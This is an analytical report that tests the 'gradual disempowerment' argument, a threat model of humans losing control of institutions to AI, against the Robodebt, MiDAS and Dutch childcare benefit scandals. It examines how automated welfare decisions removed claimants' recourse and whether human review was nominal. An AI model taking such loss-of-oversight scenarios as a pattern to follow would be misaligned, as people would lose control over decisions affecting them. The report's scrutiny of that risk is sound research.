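# Welfare automation scandals as evidence for and against gradual disempowerment by AI

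## What does the gradual disempowerment argument claim, and what would count as an early instance?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could end up unable to steer their own institutions even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power, because machines become more competitive than people at the work those institutions now need people to do. The argument concerns future machines far more capable than anything a government owned in the 2010s. But governments were already handing decisions about their citizens to software in that decade, and a few of those schemes failed badly enough to end up before courts and public inquiries.

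Three of the failures were in welfare. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against benefit recipients from 2016 to 2020. It affected half a million people, according to UTS (2026). In the Netherlands, officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments, sometimes of six figures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. Michigan's MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment insurance, wrongly accused claimants of fraud. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which tabulates legal and political challenges to government algorithms, puts the sum in the resulting lawsuit, Bauserman v. Michigan UIA, at $20 million. Whether these were early cases of gradual disempowerment or something more ordinary depends on what the argument claims.

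### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, economies and other large systems mostly produce outcomes that people want, but that nothing guarantees this. They claim it has lasted because people deliberately steer institutions, and because institutions cannot run without people and so tend to serve their interests.

Two things help keep a benefits office serving human interests. One is explicit control, the deliberate means of steering an institution. A claimant whose payments stop can appeal, complain to a member of parliament, join a lawsuit or vote against the government. The other is implicit alignment, an institution's tendency to serve human interests because it needs people's work, taxes and cooperation. The office needs clerks, and a clerk who sees that a sum makes no sense may ring the claimant before posting the letter. If the rules become cruel enough, clerks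 may work slowly, leak or resign. The treasury also gains more from a claimant who finds work and pays tax than from one who sinks into debt. Nobody designed implicit alignment as a safeguard, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

The argument depends most on its third claim, that both kinds of influence shrink if institutions come to rely less on human labour and thought. This is close to true by definition for implicit alignment, but not for explicit control, since a vote counts the same whether a clerk or a program processes the voter's benefits. For the claim to hold there too, governments must honour votes, appeals and court orders partly because they need the people behind them. Kulveit says roughly this in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, where he compares a future state run mostly by AI to today's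 oil states, which can be authoritarian because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. This claim about political incentives could be wrong, because constitutions and habits might continue to constrain governments long after they stop needing their citizens economically.

The fourth claim is that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A welfare agency with a savings target is an obvious candidate, because the target rewards raising debts whether or not anyone owes them. But this claim doesn't require anyone to have lost leverage, so a scheme could fit it without supporting the idea that citizens had lost influence over the state.

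The last two claims extend the argument from single institutions to catastrophe. Economic power brings political influence, policy shapes the economy, and culture shapes both, so a loss of human influence in one area spreads to the others. Kulveit and colleagues use this to answer the objection that people would notice the loss and stop it. They argue that people's means of stopping it erode at the same time. If people lose influence over several systems together, they end up disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and possibly unable to keep themselves alive.

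No complete case of gradual disempowerment exists, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocides, but that every such state still relied on people, who therefore kept some influence over it, and that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Australia in 2016 also relied on people, so a welfare scandal there can't be an example of a society that had stopped needing its citizens. At most, a welfare scandal could be a small-scale case of disempowerment, limited to one agency's dealings with one group of people.

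### Why states need their citizens, and why they might stop

Welfare schemes fall under the part of the argument about the state, where Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that depends on its citizens for money, force and law.

BlueDot Impact, in a summary of the argument, notes that over 70% of the UK government's income comes directly from its population through taxes. To use force, even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will follow orders, and BlueDot Impact cites Bangladesh's July 2024 revolution as one that succeeded because the military refused to fire on protesters. Of money, force and law, law matters most for welfare. It depends on people to draft statutes, interpret them, and apply them to cases the drafters never imagined.

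Officials use their discretion at this last step. A caseworker decides, for example, whether a missing form means fraud or a house move. Caseworkers can be lazy or prejudiced, so it is reasonable to want software that treats everyone alike. But as long as government relies on discretion, its orders pass through people who can see the individual in front of them. If enough of these people find an order monstrous, they will carry it out badly, whereas software will apply it regardless unless someone programs it not to.

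Kulveit and colleagues list three incentives for states to automate anyway: geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency and enhanced control. CBS News illustrates geopolitical competition with the example of an army that waits for humans to make battlefield decisions and is too slow against one that lets AI make them. Automation enhances control because a government with automated monitoring and enforcement can reach further into people's lives with fewer staff who might refuse.

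Efficiency is the incentive that best fits welfare. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, the scheme was meant to save $4.77 billion through debt recovery and lower public service costs. Geopolitics played no part in Robodebt. Control fits loosely, since the schemes extended the government's reach into people's incomes and family circumstances, but to recover money rather than to suppress opposition.

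In the general argument, the pressure to automate is hard to resist because those who resist lose out to those who don't. CBS News illustrates this with a hammer factory whose owner would like to keep his workers but has to buy robots once his competitor has them. A welfare agency has no competitor. If Australia had kept human staff on its debt calculations, it would have forgone some savings, but no rival agency would have taken its claimants away. The pressure on these governments to automate was therefore weaker than the pressure Kulveit and colleagues worry about, and a minister could have resisted it.

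Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but no longer control how they are governed. Elections and courts continue, but they matter less because the systems that actually govern no longer depend on voters or litigants. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic needs. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a version of relative disempowerment in which institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each bypass weakens the ability to deliberate, until people keep their voting rights and formal authority but the real decisions happen elsewhere. In his simulation, human capacity decays past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if governments add ways to contest decisions and some protection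 for neglected problems. These figures illustrate the claim without testing it, because they follow from the equations he chose and not from observations of any institution.

This distinction matters because the severity of a harm doesn't show who was in control. In the Dutch affair, OpenGlobalRights describes families pushed into poverty and debt, couples who separated, and some parents who died by suicide. For those families, the harm was terrible and looked much like absolute disempowerment. But governments were ruining people with paper files long before automation. The more relevant evidence is what the victims, and everyone else, could do about the harm.

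### Who has connected the scandals to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues name no welfare scheme in their summary or in the introduction, where they set out the six claims. When Kulveit explains the idea to the public, he uses the oil state as his comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and cited the passages on rentier states (states that live off resource income) as one place where the essay provided some. Sahoo builds directly on Kulveit and colleagues and names no welfare scheme in his main argument either.

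Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, comes closest to linking the welfare scandals to gradual disempowerment. He uses both Robodebt and the Dutch affair to illustrate what he calls a "gradual hollowing out of sovereignty", though he doesn't cite Kulveit and colleagues and instead draws on the history of imperial China. Ming emperors kept the sole right to approve or reject every decision, but they couldn't read everything, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Because approving a proposal took only a stroke of the brush and rejecting it meant working the problem out from scratch, the secretaries' drafts in time became the decisions. Niu argues that software now occupies the secretaries' position, so that the official keeps the formal right to decide while the power to shape the decision moves to whatever sorts the files and prepares the options.

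According to Niu, the Dutch tax authority's risk-classification algorithm sent families it marked as high risk into rigid enforcement and debt collection. Case officers could in theory review each file, but in practice they could not overcome the label. In his account of Robodebt, he stresses that debt notices were presumed correct, so recipients had to prove them wrong. He adds that the system kept the cabinet from seeing what the policy was doing and let the policy continue "long after a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the weight of the complaints".

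That last assertion, if true, would strongly support treating Robodebt as a real instance, but Niu makes it without comparing Robodebt to any manual scheme. He does test whether countries with more digitised public services have fewer AI failures on public record, using data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. As a country's online services improved, it became less likely to have any failure recorded in the AI Incident Database, but the rate of recorded incidents showed no clear relationship with digitisation. Niu reads this as a sign that digital administrations may have fewer failures on public record without being safer. The main estimate is only weakly significant, and the firmer-looking one rests on six countries. He concedes that he cannot tell from the data whether a government prevents failures or absorbs them out of public view.

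Niu's choice of cases has a problem common to all arguments from scandals, which is that they can only draw on schemes that were exposed. A scheme that wronged people and never came to light would be better evidence for Niu, but nobody could cite it. The same selection makes the optimists' case look stronger than it is, because every known scandal is a failure that somebody caught. *Beyond Explanation* marks a successful outcome for Robodebt, Bauserman and the Dutch affair, but its table also includes a much less well-known challenge to Indiana's welfare automation, which failed in 2012.

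Other writers draw looser connections. Moynihan says the lessons of Robodebt grow more relevant in the age of AI. A commentary in Crikey calls it a lesson in "the catastrophic harm of non-human administration of human life", though the same passage also blames a human desire for cost-efficiency.

### Instance, precursor or analogy

These writers are not all making the same claim, and much of the disagreement about the scandals comes from running three claims together.

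In an instance of gradual disempowerment, an agency replaces its caseworkers with software, people lose influence over the agency as a result, and the agency then has less reason to care about them. A precursor is a condition that makes this process easier without being an example of it, such as linking the tax and benefits databases or passing a law that lets a computer make decisions that previously required an official. The Australian disability insurance bill that UTS criticised in June 2026, on the ground that it would enable automated decisions with few safeguards, is at most a precursor. An analogy only resembles gradual disempowerment. Robodebt would be an analogy if a minister could have produced the same outcome by ordering staff to send the same wrong letters by hand, because the software would then have made no difference.

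Instances, precursors and analogies differ in their value as evidence. An instance would show that the mechanism can operate in a rich democracy, even with primitive software, which ought to make a sceptic take the argument more seriously. A precursor shows that a path to disempowerment exists, but not that anyone will be forced to take it. An analogy may help people picture the danger, but should barely change their estimate of its likelihood. Moynihan's reading is closest to a precursor. Crikey's language suggests an instance, but its argument is mostly an analogy. Niu claims an instance of his own mechanism, which is not quite the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

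### The four tests

In this report, a welfare scheme counts as an early instance of gradual disempowerment if it passes four tests: substitution, causation, weakened incentive and persistence. The tests are this report's own, derived from the six claims but not proposed by Kulveit and colleagues.

*Substitution* means that machines replaced human judgement. A program that prints letters after an official has decided does not qualify. Where officials stayed on, the test is whether they could change results and did. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, suggests measuring this by tracking how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) presented survey respondents with an extreme fictional case, a welfare system in which AI processes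 every application, the government has laid off numerous officials, and the remaining staff "can barely review or correct the AI's decisions".

*Causation* means that people lost recourse because of the substitution. Recourse is a person's practical ability to have a decision explained, re-examined by someone with power to change it, and put right. The scandals are most likely to mislead here, because each involves both automation and a loss of recourse, but the loss may have another cause. A harsh statute, a short appeal deadline or an understaffed phone line can take recourse away without automation. The useful comparison is with the same rules administered by people.

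*Weakened incentive* means that the state had less reason to respond to the people it harmed than it had before it automated. This part of the argument is distinctive to Kulveit and colleagues. Many people have warned that computers make bureaucracies unaccountable, but few of them had in mind that a government might stop needing the people it governs.

*Persistence* means that the loss resisted correction. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a permanent loss, which a scheme that has ended cannot demonstrate, so we can only check whether the ordinary means of correction failed and whether any of the loss outlasted the scheme. A long duration suggests persistence but doesn't establish it, because bad policies often last for years without disempowering anyone, except in the usual sense that some people lost an election.

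The tests differ in how much a failure counts against the argument. No government in the 2010s had AI that could replace its taxpayers or its army, so Kulveit and colleagues would expect the scandals to fail the test of weakened incentive, and a failure there is only weak evidence that they are wrong. A pass would be surprising and would strongly support the argument. A failure on causation would be more damaging. If automation took no recourse away even from poor and isolated people facing a crude system that nobody could question, that would cast some doubt on the claim that replacing people weakens their control, at the scale where the claim is easiest to check.

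### The rival reading

A second account of the scandals needs no new mechanism. Elected governments chose these harms, and democratic institutions ended them.

The view that the software was only an instrument of government has considerable support. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the software itself disempowered anyone. People set Robodebt's savings target. According to a University of Antwerp summary, the Dutch affair had legal, political and socio-economic causes as well as machine learning, and the algorithms played only "a certain part" in a process that lasted seven years. Niu himself cites the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which emphasized rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and the lack of effective remedies. Legislators and officials were responsible for all three.

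The way the scandals ended also counts against calling them gradual disempowerment. A federal court ruled Robodebt unlawful, and the government ended it and agreed to a settlement that Moynihan puts at $1.8 billion. After a change of government, the new one quickly set up a royal commission. The whole Dutch government resigned in early 2021. In Michigan, claimants sued and got money. Courts, elections, inquiries and resignations are the plainest forms of explicit control, which should have been failing if humans were being gradually disempowered. Someone who knew politics but nothing about AI would recognize the sequence, in which a government goes after an unpopular group to save money, breaks the law, denies it and eventually pays.

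Kulveit and colleagues expect people to choose every step towards disempowerment, each for a sensible local reason, so the fact that politicians chose the schemes does not count against their argument. The two readings disagree over whether automation changed what citizens could do once a government had chosen a scheme. If the rival reading is right, clerks applying the same rules would have done about the same damage, victims would have had about the same trouble getting anyone to listen, and the courts and voters would have stopped the scheme at about the same time.

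## How did people lose the means to contest automated welfare decisions?

To contest a welfare decision, a person has to hear about it, understand the reasons for it, reach someone who can change it, find evidence and appeal in time, ideally before the agency starts taking money. Trouble at one step can make the others useless. For example, a right of appeal does little to help someone who first hears of a debt from a debt collector. Claimants in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands had trouble at different steps, and software caused only some of it.

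### Robodebt: how an average became a debt

At the end of September 2016, Centrelink, the agency that pays most Australian benefits, wrote to a woman about her earnings from two employers between 2010 and 2012. Glenn (2017) calls her Ms H in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. He investigated complaints about federal agencies as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, and hers was one of several he traced from the first letter onwards.

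The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared benefit records with tax records since 2004. The comparison turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff had time to investigate about 20,000 of them. In each case a compliance officer would ask the recipient for payslips. If she couldn't supply them, the officer would write to her employer and use the department's legal powers to get the payroll records. The officer could spread her annual income evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information".

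The department released the first 1,000 cases into its automated system in July 2016 and opened it fully that September. It expected about 783,000 interventions in the 2016–17 financial year, nearly forty times the old annual number, and covered discrepancies going back to 2010–11. It could work on that scale partly because it stopped writing to employers. Recipients now had to find out what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes six years earlier, and enter the figures on a website. If they didn't, the software filled the gaps by averaging the income in their tax record, which officers had previously done only as a last resort.

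Averaging is a bad guide to benefit debts because Centrelink pays by the fortnight and people's earnings change from one fortnight to the next. Suppose a person earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. She tells Centrelink that she is earning nothing, which is true. The tax record contains only her annual total of A$15,600. Averaging divides that total by 26 and assigns her A$600 in every fortnight, including the ones when she had no job. The real benefit rules are more complicated, but take a simplified taper in which benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The system then infers this overpayment:

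0.50 × (A$600 − A$150) = A$225 a fortnight

13 × A$225 = A$2,925

She owes nothing and gets a bill for A$2,925.

The example assumes that the tax record showed the job lasting all year. The department averaged earnings over the recorded period of employment, so a correct end date would have prevented this error. Ms H's tax record wrongly showed her working for one business throughout 2010–11, when she had left in November 2010. For casual workers, correct dates weren't enough, because their earnings rose and fell while they were employed.

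Averaging can also work in the claimant's favour. If the same person had stayed on benefit all year, the simplified taper should have cut her payments by A$525 in each working fortnight (assuming that her benefit was at least that large), or A$6,825 altogether. Averaging would cut them by A$225 in all 26 fortnights, or A$5,850, and leave her A$975 better off. Glenn found that averaging helped some people and overstated the debts of others. When he asked which error was more common, the department told him that it hadn't modelled this, so it was billing people without knowing how often, or by how much, it was overcharging them.

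Ms H did not answer the first letter, so the software applied the tax figures and produced a debt of A$5,874.53. On 3 November she asked online for a reassessment, explained that she had left the job, and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. Centrelink wanted payslips and a separation certificate, which she couldn't get because the business had changed hands several times. On 23 November a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, and the next day the department wrote that she didn't need to do anything more. A week later a debt collection agency demanded the full amount.

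She rang Centrelink on 8 December, and staff sent her back to the website. On 13 December she spoke to an officer who, by her account, told her that she could do nothing without the documents and that it was up to her to contact the employer. But Centrelink had already contacted the employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date she left. The confirmation had been in her file for six years. In January 2017 a manual reassessment reduced her debt to zero.

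People made several of the mistakes in her case, as the department admitted to Glenn. But under the old process, an officer would have had to find evidence of her fortnightly earnings, or have tried and failed to find it, before raising a debt. Now the department raised the debt first, and she had to get past the website, the call centre and a compliance officer to have it removed.

### Silence, confirmation and proof

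Many people never got as far as Ms H because the department sent its letters to the last address it had, or to an online government account, and some recipients had been off benefits for years. One woman was overseas when her letters went to her parents' house, where she no longer lived. Another had opened her online account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She found the debt notice days before giving birth, and by the time she could deal with it, the department had passed the debt to collectors.

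Those who did read the letter could easily misunderstand it. Until 20 January 2017, the department's letter didn't include the number of its compliance helpline or mention that people could ask for more time or for an officer's help. The department asked people to "confirm" their income. A casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S did so because the annual total was right, without realising that he was agreeing to have his income averaged. The department then said he owed A$3,777.43, though he said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. It later reduced the debt to zero.

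Mr S's case matters because his honest answer produced the debt. Another complainant, Ms D, had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but she couldn't work out how to enter fortnightly earnings on the website. She asked for a reassessment and says she received a text message upholding the debt at two o'clock the next morning. After she handed in her payslips and asked again, a specialist reduced the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

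Getting help from a person was possible but difficult. People who couldn't find the helpline rang Centrelink's general numbers and waited. Many complainants' records carried an instruction to refer the person to their online account if they got in touch. One man said he was told he couldn't have an appointment, and that if he went to an office, staff would point him to a computer and leave him to use it on his own.

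People also had trouble finding evidence of their past earnings. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, and Centrelink's website had at first told them to keep employment records for six months, but the department was now asking about wages from six years earlier. Some employers had closed, lost their payroll data or paid in cash, and a few were violent former partners. The department had always accepted bank statements when nothing better existed, yet staff told several people that only payslips were acceptable.

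If a person did not respond within 21 days, the software applied the average, and the department could add a 10 per cent recovery fee. The law reserved this fee for people who had no reasonable excuse for failing to provide information, but the department charged it automatically to anyone who had made no contact, including people who had never received the letter. Unpaid debts then went to private collectors.

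The department's 2015 pilot gave it good reason to expect that most people wouldn't respond. Only 40 per cent got in touch after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax data. If the other half supplied their own figures, only about one person in five had a debt based on anything except the tax record. Some of the others will have owed money. But when a system treats silence as agreement, its results depend heavily on who doesn't respond, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. Centrelink was supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but it did so inconsistently, and the markers that identified them in its records often lapsed.

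Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Normally, someone who claims that you owe money has to prove it, and under the manual process the department at least had to look for evidence of what a person earned. Under Robodebt, the department needed only a discrepancy to start with, and recipients had to prove that it wasn't a debt, without the department's power to demand records from employers or banks. Glenn thought this was unreasonable when the evidence was years old or out of reach, and asked the department to use its powers for people who had tried and failed to get the records themselves.

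Software was only partly responsible for this reversal. From July 2015, a year before the automated system opened, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. The department had evidently decided to shift the burden before it had the software to do so at scale, which supports the view that officials were responsible. But everyone who responded during the manual phase spoke to a compliance officer who could listen, use judgement and enter the figures for them. Automation removed that conversation as a routine step. The manual phase is the closest thing to a test of the same rules in human hands, but it dealt with higher-risk discrepancies, in which a real debt was more likely.

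Glenn was milder about the system than later critics. He was satisfied that it calculated debts accurately if people entered the right information. He also objected to journalists treating the roughly 20 per cent of people who turned out to owe nothing as an error rate, since the manual process had produced a similar figure. He was right that it isn't an error rate, but the figure isn't very reassuring either, because it counts people who gave an explanation and had it accepted, and leaves out anyone who never saw the letter and paid a wrong debt. His case histories come from people who complained, so they don't show how common such errors were among the 126,571 people who received a debt notice from the system in 2016.

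When the royal commission reported in 2023, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

The department stopped raising debts solely on averages in November 2019. An Australian Senate inquiry estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the department had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private collectors.

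### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan used a similar average to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect suspected fraud, decide whether it had happened and collect the money. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the process most fully in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit that five former claimants brought against officials and contractors involved in the system.

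One of them, Khadija Cole, received unemployment benefits from March to June 2014. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency asked them for a weekly breakdown. If an employer didn't provide one, MiDAS divided the quarterly total equally among the 13 weeks. Cole argued that this had happened to her, and the agency's figures make it plausible. They show wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June, and an overpayment of $362 in each week, or $4,706 in total.

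Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant intentionally misrepresented something, which a wage record can't establish. The agency therefore had its MiDAS software send each suspected claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. One of the eight possible answers to the second question was "I needed the money". MiDAS treated anyone who chose it as guilty of intentional fraud, even if she had answered no to the first question. It did the same to people who answered that somebody else had filed or certified the claim for them. The software applied fixed rules that turned particular answers into findings, and it had no way to determine whether a person had meant to mislead anyone.

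The system also recorded a fraud finding by default against people who didn't answer in time. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had ten days to respond, and those who used the post had fourteen. The agency put Cole's questionnaire about her wages in her online account on 12 February 2015, got no answer, and found her guilty of fraud on 26 February. Federal Labor Department reviewers found that in most of the intentional misrepresentation cases they examined, the finding had followed automatically from an unreturned form.

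The agency's practices made people unlikely to return the forms. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, so many of the people it flagged had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. The emails it sent told them to look at their correspondence but didn't mention eligibility or fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency did not record that the address was out of date, and MiDAS kept sending letters there. Another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, told the agency by phone in December 2014 that she was living in a homeless shelter. The agency updated her address but never sent the questionnaire again, and the following month it found her guilty of fraud.

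The agency then sent two notices, one about the overpayment and one accusing the claimant of misleading the agency. They had the same title and form number, often had different case numbers, and did not refer to each other. The second did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had lied. In a further ruling in 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the system's forms did not give people adequate notice that they were accused of fraud.

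A claimant then had 30 days to protest. If she missed the deadline, the agency could still hear her case for good cause, but it didn't mention this in its notices. For overpayments of $500 or more, Michigan charged a penalty of four times the overpayment, plus interest at 1 per cent a month. The penalty on Cole's $4,706 was therefore $18,824. If a claimant didn't pay, MiDAS sent requests to intercept her state and federal tax refunds, and if those didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages. It collected $5,983.71 from another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, between May 2014 and July 2016.

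Protesting on time didn't necessarily stop an agency from taking someone's money before reviewing their evidence. According to the facts alleged in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website within the deadline. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent the matter back, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It didn't review the information he had sent until that September. It then accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and declared its earlier decisions "null and void", and he got his money back.

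### Did a right of appeal amount to recourse?

A federal appeals court saw the Michigan process much more favourably. Its 2023 ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), lists the remedies open to claimants: they could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, ask for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. The agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices months or years before it took any money. The court held that they could not sue the two supervisors still in the case, because no clear precedent showed that this kind of process might be unlawful. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

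Some of the evidence also counted against the claimants. Someone opened lead plaintiff Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. Cole's account was also used often. The district judge thought MiDAS had probably denied some people a fair hearing, but he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone it had processed, partly because some people ignored their notices and others never received them.

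The state's later review is better evidence than either ruling of whether the appeal process worked for people in general, because it concentrated on people who hadn't appealed. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had challenged. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had resolved, or roughly 34,000 findings. These would have stood if a claimant's appeal had been the only way to overturn them. The rate was even higher in an earlier batch, where 20,965 of 22,427 findings were overturned (Associated Press, 2017).

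Some of the 34,000 people whose cases were reversed may still have been overpaid. Examiners reviewing cases under a legal settlement overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, so many reversals may show only that the agency had no proof of intent. But intent was the justification for the fourfold penalty, so whatever these people owed, the agency had punished them for something it hadn't shown they did. The several layers of appeal didn't catch this because almost everything depended on a person responding within 30 days to a message she might not have seen.

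It is not entirely clear how much of this the computer did. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan put the number of people whose fraud cases involved MiDAS in some way at 67,740. The agency estimated that only 14.8 per cent of findings in the period were potentially automatic, as an earlier group of plaintiffs had defined the term, but its own review attributed 40,195 cases to the computer. The agency's two figures are hard to reconcile and evidently use different definitions. Staff could open a file or issue a finding themselves, but they could use the same fixed rules when issuing findings, so a person's name on a case did not always mean that anybody had used judgement.

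According to the court record, a contractor, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation as a way to change a Michigan agency's culture, in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too hard on claimants. Few, if any, documents in these cases come closer to describing implicit alignment and proposing to remove it. The staff's reluctance gave claimants some protection that no statute provided and that MiDAS lacked, though such reluctance can also let real fraud through. The recommendation shows that the contractor saw the clerks' discretion as a problem that software could solve, but it doesn't prove that state officials adopted MiDAS for this reason.

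### The Dutch affair: software chose the files, officials made the demands

In the Netherlands, software did much less. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the final amount after the year ended. A risk-classification model scored applications, and officials checked those that scored highest. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a foreign parent could be more likely to face a check than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. Nationality is no evidence that someone has filled in a form wrongly, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of it was unlawful and discriminatory.

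The model's role largely ended with selecting parents for review. It did not calculate what they owed or decide whether they had committed fraud. An official would then ask for contracts, invoices and proof that the parent had paid her own share of the childcare costs. If any of these was missing or incomplete, the tax authority could demand repayment of the whole year's benefit, not only the part in doubt. For example, a hypothetical mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000. Over several years, such demands could add up to the six-figure sums that OpenGlobalRights reports.

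A parent in this position usually knew that she faced a demand, but she had difficulty contesting its reasons and its size. She didn't know that a model had scored her, so she couldn't argue that the score was wrong. If she appealed on the ground that repaying everything was out of proportion to a missing receipt, judges until October 2019 accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. A human official applying the same reading of the law would have sent her the same bill.

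Officials also decided how hard to press for the money. Most people who cannot pay a tax authority all they owe at once can expect to repay it in affordable instalments. The Dutch authority refused such plans to parents it classed as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay the full debt at once, and the authority could withhold their other benefits to recover it, so a family that could perhaps have managed a small monthly payment lost other income as well.

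Some families also entered the process without being selected by the model. When officials suspected a childminding agency, they sometimes stopped payments to the parents who used it as a group, which required no risk score. On this evidence, the University of Antwerp summary seems about right in giving algorithms only a limited part in the affair, at least for the repayment demands.

Niu gives the software a larger role. In his account, case officers couldn't in practice overcome a high-risk label, which suggests that the score influenced everything they did afterwards. If he is right, a parent whom the model had selected was less likely to get an open-minded hearing than one whose file an official had picked at random. But the two most damaging rules, full repayment and the refusal of payment plans, came from law and policy.

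### Where recourse failed

The case for blaming automation is therefore strongest at the start of the Australian and Michigan processes, where software issued a decision when a person did not answer a message, and weakest in the Dutch courts and collection offices. The table shows what went wrong at each point.

| Point | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people didn't check | Emails did not mention fraud, and post kept going to addresses that had failed | Parents knew of the demand but not of the risk score |
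| Reasons | The department did not clearly explain that it would average people's income | The notices did not explain why the agency thought a claimant had lied | Parents could not find out why the model had selected them |
| Contact | The first letters left out the helpline number, and staff sent people back to the website | The agency often found fraud without any member of staff assessing the claimant's honesty | Parents dealt with officials who, on Niu's account, could not overcome the high-risk label |
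| Proof | Recipients had to reconstruct fortnightly earnings from as far back as 2010 | A claimant who didn't answer, or who chose the wrong answer, counted as having intended fraud | One missing document could cost a parent the whole year's benefit |
| Appeal | Reassessment could remove a debt, but only for people who knew to ask and kept asking | The 30 days could run out before a claimant knew of the finding | Until October 2019, judges accepted demands for full repayment |
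| Enforcement | Private collectors pursued people, in some cases during a reassessment | The agency seized tax refunds and wages, and took Bauserman's refund despite his protest | The tax authority refused payment plans to parents whom it classed as deliberate or grossly negligent |

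## Where human review remained, could it change the outcome?

Agency employees handled Michelle Davison's fraud case. Davison, a Michigan claimant, told the agency by phone that she was living in a homeless shelter, and it found her guilty of fraud the following month. When she and others sued, a claims examiner swore that he had decided her case himself and that his manager had approved it. The computer log mostly supports his account. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS put the word "batch" beside each stage it completed on its own. In the relevant part of Davison's file, that word appears beside only one entry, and employees' names appear beside the rest. But the examiner had no answer from Davison to consider, because the agency had mailed its questions to an address where she probably no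 longer lived. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

Review of this sort is nominal because the reviewer lacks the information, time or authority to change the result. If most of the human review in these schemes was nominal, machines had replaced human judgement even in cases recorded under an official's name.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a decision only if she knows what it is based on, has time to question it, has the power to decide differently, and won't suffer for doing so.

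Hyon Pak, another of the Michigan plaintiffs, had a reviewer who seems to have misunderstood his file. In September 2012, before MiDAS existed, he answered three fraud questionnaires. He ignored two more that arrived in October, apparently because he thought they were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later the software closed them, and the agency issued its findings the same day. Another employee later swore that she had decided the cases, and that she would have considered his answers "had he responded". She may have been thinking of the October forms, but her colleague had just entered his answers to the other three. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

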